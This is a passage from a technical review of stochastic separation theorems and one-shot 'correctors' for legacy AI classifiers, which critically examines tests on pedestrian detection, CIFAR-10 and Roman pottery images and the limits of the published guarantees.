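They applied this to 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people, which the face-recognition network FaceNet had converted into lists of 128 numbers. Principal component analysis reduced these to 57 dimensions. By the separability measure, the data behaved like a sphere in 16 dimensions at α = 0.8 and 14 at α = 0.9. When only failures between photographs of different people were counted, the dimensions were 27 and 19. The logarithm of 13,233 is 9.5, so the dimension was hardly "much greater" than the logarithm of the number of photographs. At α = 0.8, Fisher's rule could not separate 29% of the photographs from all the others. Only 0.3% were inseparable from a photograph of someone else, so most of the failures came from clusters of photographs of the same person.

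The estimated dimension changes with α, so no single number fully describes these data. It also depends on the quality of the bounds. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin point out that using half the true growth rate b would make the estimate off by a factor of two.

High dimension does not help separate near-duplicates. If a correct case y differs from the error x by 1% of the length of x, then (x, y) is at least 0.99(x, x), so α must be at least 0.99 and the margin is at most 1% of that length. In the face data, the few failures that persisted at α = 0.99 came from two pairs of identical images labeled with different names. No classifier using only the images could tell such a pair apart, so the remedy was to correct the labels.

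### Open questions

By 2020 the group had settled several of its own questions. It had proved the log-concave conjecture, offered SmAC in reply to Donoho and Tanner, and replaced many unspecified constants with explicit ones. It had also asked whether a dimension much greater than log N is always the right requirement. General log-concave data instead require the square root of the dimension to be much greater than log N.

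In 2021 Gorban and colleagues considered the general picture clear for regular distributions, but they still lacked sharp estimates for some classes. They called their estimates for ellipsoidal granules "far from being sharp" and left detailed analysis of particular distributions to future work.

Checking the conditions on real data is harder. A million recorded situations in 100 dimensions leave almost all of the space unsampled, so they cannot show that the density has no narrow peaks. Gorban and colleagues say that the notion of a probability distribution in high dimensions may raise more questions than it answers, and they propose an alternative foundation that lets the dimension go to infinity. For a working system, the practical option is to measure separability directly on the stored data, but this does not prove anything about the next error, which may come from a different distribution.

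## What happened when correctors were tested

Three of the group's tests, from 2016, 2021 and 2024, show how far the geometric results hold in practice. All three used image classifiers that are small by today's standards.

### Building a corrector

The corrector for a single error follows from Fisher's rule in six steps:

1. Record the legacy system's signals in many situations where it works normally, and in the situation x where it made the labelled error.
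2. Subtract the mean m of the normal situations from every record.
3. Reduce the records to their leading principal components and whiten them.
4. Take the error's position in the rescaled coordinates as the discriminant w. In the original coordinates, the same rule has weights S⁻¹(x − m).
5. Score each situation by its inner product with w, and set the threshold at a fraction α of the error's own score.
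6. Attach a replacement decision, which becomes the output whenever a new situation scores above the threshold.

To correct several errors with one rule, the group replaces x with the average of the errors and adds the errors' covariance matrix to that of the normal situations. It then sets the threshold at the lowest score among the errors.

### A pedestrian detector

In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban, Burton and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard image-recognition network, to detect pedestrians, using 114,000 images with a pedestrian and 375,000 without. The network classified every training image correctly, but still reported pedestrians in new images that contained none. The correctors used 4,096 numbers per image from a late layer of the network. They ran only on reported pedestrians and deleted the reports they classified as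 errors, so the tests don't cover missed pedestrians, arguably the more dangerous mistake.

| Test | How the rule was found | False reports removed | Correct reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single errors, no whitening | Direct formula | 1 in each of 25 trials | about 2,400 of 114,000 per trial |
| Single errors, with whitening | Direct formula | 1 in each of 25 trials | 0 of 114,000 |
| 25 errors at once, more than 87 components | Direct formula | 25 of 25 | 0 of 114,000 |
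| Nottingham street video | Support vector machine | 13 of 189 | 0 of 2,896 |
| INRIA test images | Support vector machine | 31 of 31 | 1 of 490 |
| Linthescher street video | Support vector machine | 9 of 9 | 118 of 4,288 |

Whitening cut the loss of correct reports from 2% to zero. Fifty principal components were enough for single errors but too few for 25 errors at once, because averaging the errors brings the boundary closer to the cloud. The average of 25 perpendicular vectors of equal length is a fifth as long as each of them.

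Gorban, Burton and colleagues conclude that single-neuron correctors fixed more than ten mistakes without any damage. On the Nottingham video, this conclusion rests on 13 errors removed by a support vector machine. That result shows that a suitable hyperplane exists, but a support vector machine isn't a one-shot correction. When they applied the direct formula to the same video, correcting a single error caused no damage, but the losses grew as they added more errors to the rule. The formula also removed many more false reports than the ones used to build it.

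### From a known error to the next one

A rule that separates a known error from 114,000 stored cases may miss the next similar error, or override correct decisions outside that set. Gorban and Tyukin acknowledged this in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, where they called the question of whether a correction generalises "of great practical importance". Their theorems concern a single correction. They expected one hyperplane to separate a group of independent errors from the remaining cases only if there were fewer errors in the group than dimensions in the space.

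The geometry gives new correct cases some protection. If they come from the same distribution as the 114,000 stored cases, fewer than 3 in 100,000 will probably cross a boundary that none of the stored cases crossed. But the network had trained on those 114,000 images and learned to classify them perfectly, so their signals were probably cleaner than those from new footage. On the Linthescher video, the corrector deleted 13 correct reports for every false one.

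A corrector can catch new errors only if they cluster around old ones. If errors were scattered at random in many dimensions, any two would be nearly perpendicular, and a rule built on one would miss the other. Some errors in the Nottingham video evidently did cluster this way, since the direct formula removed errors it had not been built on. This is weak evidence about errors elsewhere, because neighbouring frames of a video show almost the same scene.

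### Multi-correctors

Gorban and colleagues ran a better test of generalisation in their 2021 paper, using CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on 45,000 photographs from nine of the classes, leaving out trucks. The network correctly labelled 84% of the photographs it was trained on and 73% of 9,000 new ones.

The paper's *multi-corrector* consists of several elementary correctors and a dispatcher that sends each situation to one of them. In the general design, each elementary corrector handles one cluster of errors. The tested version clusters the correct cases instead. It finds the cluster centre nearest to the new situation, then applies that cluster's Fisher rule to classify the situation as a correct case or an error.

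Gorban and colleagues built a ten-cluster multi-corrector to predict the network's errors, using the roughly 7,200 mistakes it had made on its training photographs. They reduced 393 internal signals to 20 principal components. On the new photographs, the multi-corrector flagged about 70% of the network's errors and about 30% of its correct answers. At those rates, it would catch about 1,700 errors and wrongly flag nearly 2,000 correct answers, so fewer than half of its alarms would be genuine. The test covered only error prediction, and the multi-corrector did not supply better labels.

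The same algorithm taught the system to recognise trucks, using 5,000 truck photographs in place of the errors. Gorban and colleagues report the results as curves of hits against false alarms, not as a single success rate. Performance improved up to about ten clusters and then levelled off. Building the ten-cluster version took 1.32 seconds on a laptop, while training the original network on the same laptop had taken more than ten hours. Gorban and colleagues still do not recommend multi-correctors as a replacement for deeper retraining.

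With 300 components and 300 clusters, performance on new photographs collapsed. Each rule then had to fit 300 dimensions using about 170 photographs. Extra dimensions help only when there are enough data to estimate the spread in each. The separation theorems don't account for this requirement because they assume the data are already whitened.

The theorems also don't easily explain the good results in 20 dimensions. At α = 0.8 and a 1% risk, the basic theorem covers only 121 stored situations, even if the error is uniformly distributed. Gorban and colleagues suggest that the number of clusters matters here, not the number of points. A simpler explanation is that a 70% success rate does not require the near-perfect separation that the theorem describes.

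### Guarantees and the option to abstain

Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, take a different approach to generalisation. They infer how a corrector will perform on new cases from its performance on a sample, without requiring high dimension or a particular shape of distribution. Their corrector only accepts or rejects the legacy system's answer. After a rejection, the system can abstain and pass the case to a human expert or another model instead of finding the right label itself.

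For each label that the classifier can give, the method reduces the signals to a single score on which errors tend to be low. The engineer chooses a fraction Δ and sets the threshold so that this fraction of the M known errors falls at or below it. A standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, limits how far the scores in a sample are likely to differ from those in the whole population. It follows that the corrector will reject a new error with probability at least

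(Δ − ε)(1 − 2exp(−2Mε²)),

for whichever ε between 0 and Δ makes this largest. With Δ = 0.9, having 100 known errors guarantees that the corrector rejects at least 73% of new ones, and having 1,000 guarantees 84%. A single known error guarantees less than 10%, whatever the value of Δ. The price of the guarantee is therefore one-shot correction, the feature that made the original method attractive.

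A corrector that rejected every answer would satisfy this guarantee, so Tyukin and colleagues also bound the probability of accepting a correct answer. That bound depends on how many correct answers score above the threshold, which the engineer cannot know before collecting the data.

Both bounds assume that the corrector's training examples and the future cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the assumption that the 2021 paper called very strong. They also require the engineer to choose the classifier, the signals and the scoring rule without using the corrector's training examples.

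Tyukin and colleagues tested the method on a network that sorted photographs of broken Roman pottery into five forms. They had too few labelled photographs to keep a separate set for calculating the scoring rules, so they used the corrector's own training examples, although their theorem requires a separate set. They argue that Fisher's rule is stable enough to limit the effect of this reuse. The table shows the results on 887 test photographs, grouped by the network's label.

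| Label given | Known errors used | Guaranteed limit on errors accepted | Errors accepted in the test | Answers right without corrector | Accepted answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1 | 288 | 19% | 12% | 64% | 81% |
| Form 2 | 53 | 43% | 31% | 48% | 69% |
| Form 3 | 64 | 39% | 58% | 57% | 65% |
| Form 4 | 1,562 | 9% | 4% | 30% | 47% |
| Form 5 | 45 | 46% | 73% | 71% | 74% |

The accepted answers were more reliable for every form. Tyukin and colleagues report a decline for form 4, but they compare the share of form 4 pieces that the network recognised before correction with the share of accepted "form 4" answers that were right. The share of "form 4" answers that were right rose from 30% before correction to 47% after it.

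The correctors made the system more reliable by making it answer much less often. The network alone labelled 42% of the 887 photographs correctly. With the correctors, the system labelled only 157 photographs and got 108 of those (69%) right. It withheld about 90% of the wrong answers, but also 71% of the right ones. That may suit an archaeologist who can look at the remaining photographs, but it would be of little use where nobody is available to label them.

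For forms 3 and 5, the correctors accepted a larger share of errors than the guaranteed limit. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to small numbers, since the test contained only 12 and 15 errors with these labels. If the true rates were exactly at the limits, chance would produce results at least this bad about 14% of the time for form 3 and 3% for form 5. Chance is a plausible explanation for form 3 but a weak one for form 5, where reuse of training data seems at least as likely a cause.

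*Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (2024), a journal article by the same nine authors, adds a test on moderating the responses of large language models without retraining them. It also extends the approach to settings where class frequencies change over time. If the data within a class change, an engineer can update, remove or replace the corrector without changing the classifier.

Other researchers have tried to correct language models by different means. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that many models overlook errors in their own output but respond to errors from outside. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced this blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training or an external classifier. *SERC* (2026) treats a model's response as a message corrupted by noise and replaces incorrect statements with verified facts, whereas the 2024 correctors do not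 supply replacement answers. An 8-billion-parameter model using *SERC* was more factually precise than a 14-billion-parameter model using a rival method.

### When correctors accumulate

Every corrector adds a small chance of overriding a correct decision. If each one overrode 0.01% of correct decisions, a thousand could override up to 10%. Gorban and colleagues compare accumulating correctors to *technical debt*, software engineers' term for quick fixes that make later work harder. In their view, each correction uses up some of the blessing of dimensionality, so later correctors may be less likely to succeed.

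The dispatcher prevents some conflicts by sending each situation to only one elementary corrector. When someone reports a new error, the dispatcher is supposed to revise its clusters and choose a corrector, which then learns the error using a direct formula. In the CIFAR-10 tests, Gorban and colleagues built the clusters once and did not revise them, so it is unclear how well earlier corrections would work after a revision.

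For large systems, Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin propose eventually using the corrected system to train the uncorrected one. The legacy system and its multi-corrector together label a stream of new data, and the legacy system is then retrained on those labels. They call this *interiorisation*, a term from psychology for making a skill part of oneself. Gorban had already proposed combining correctors with knowledge transfer between AI systems in 2018, hoping to avoid direct human expertise.

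Interiorisation requires the retraining that correctors were meant to avoid, although it would deal with many errors at once instead of one at a time. The system could still lose old skills, and it would also learn from the corrector's false alarms, which outnumbered correct ones in the CIFAR-10 test. The 2021 paper does not test interiorisation, which seems safe only if someone checks the labels or the corrector is much more accurate than the CIFAR-10 one.

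Engineers still lack a precise criterion for whether a dataset has enough dimensions for the method, and a rule for choosing the signals. Clustering helped less when Gorban and colleagues used only 137 of the 393 signals, so the choice matters. The 2016 paper suggested that a second neuron could reduce the damage from correcting many errors together, but left this for later work. The vulnerability that comes with easy separability, noted in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, also remains, although Gorban and colleagues hope that correctors could repair the effects of attacks. Tyukin and colleagues leave open whether correctors would do better with separate rules for more complicated patterns in the classifier's output, not just for each label.
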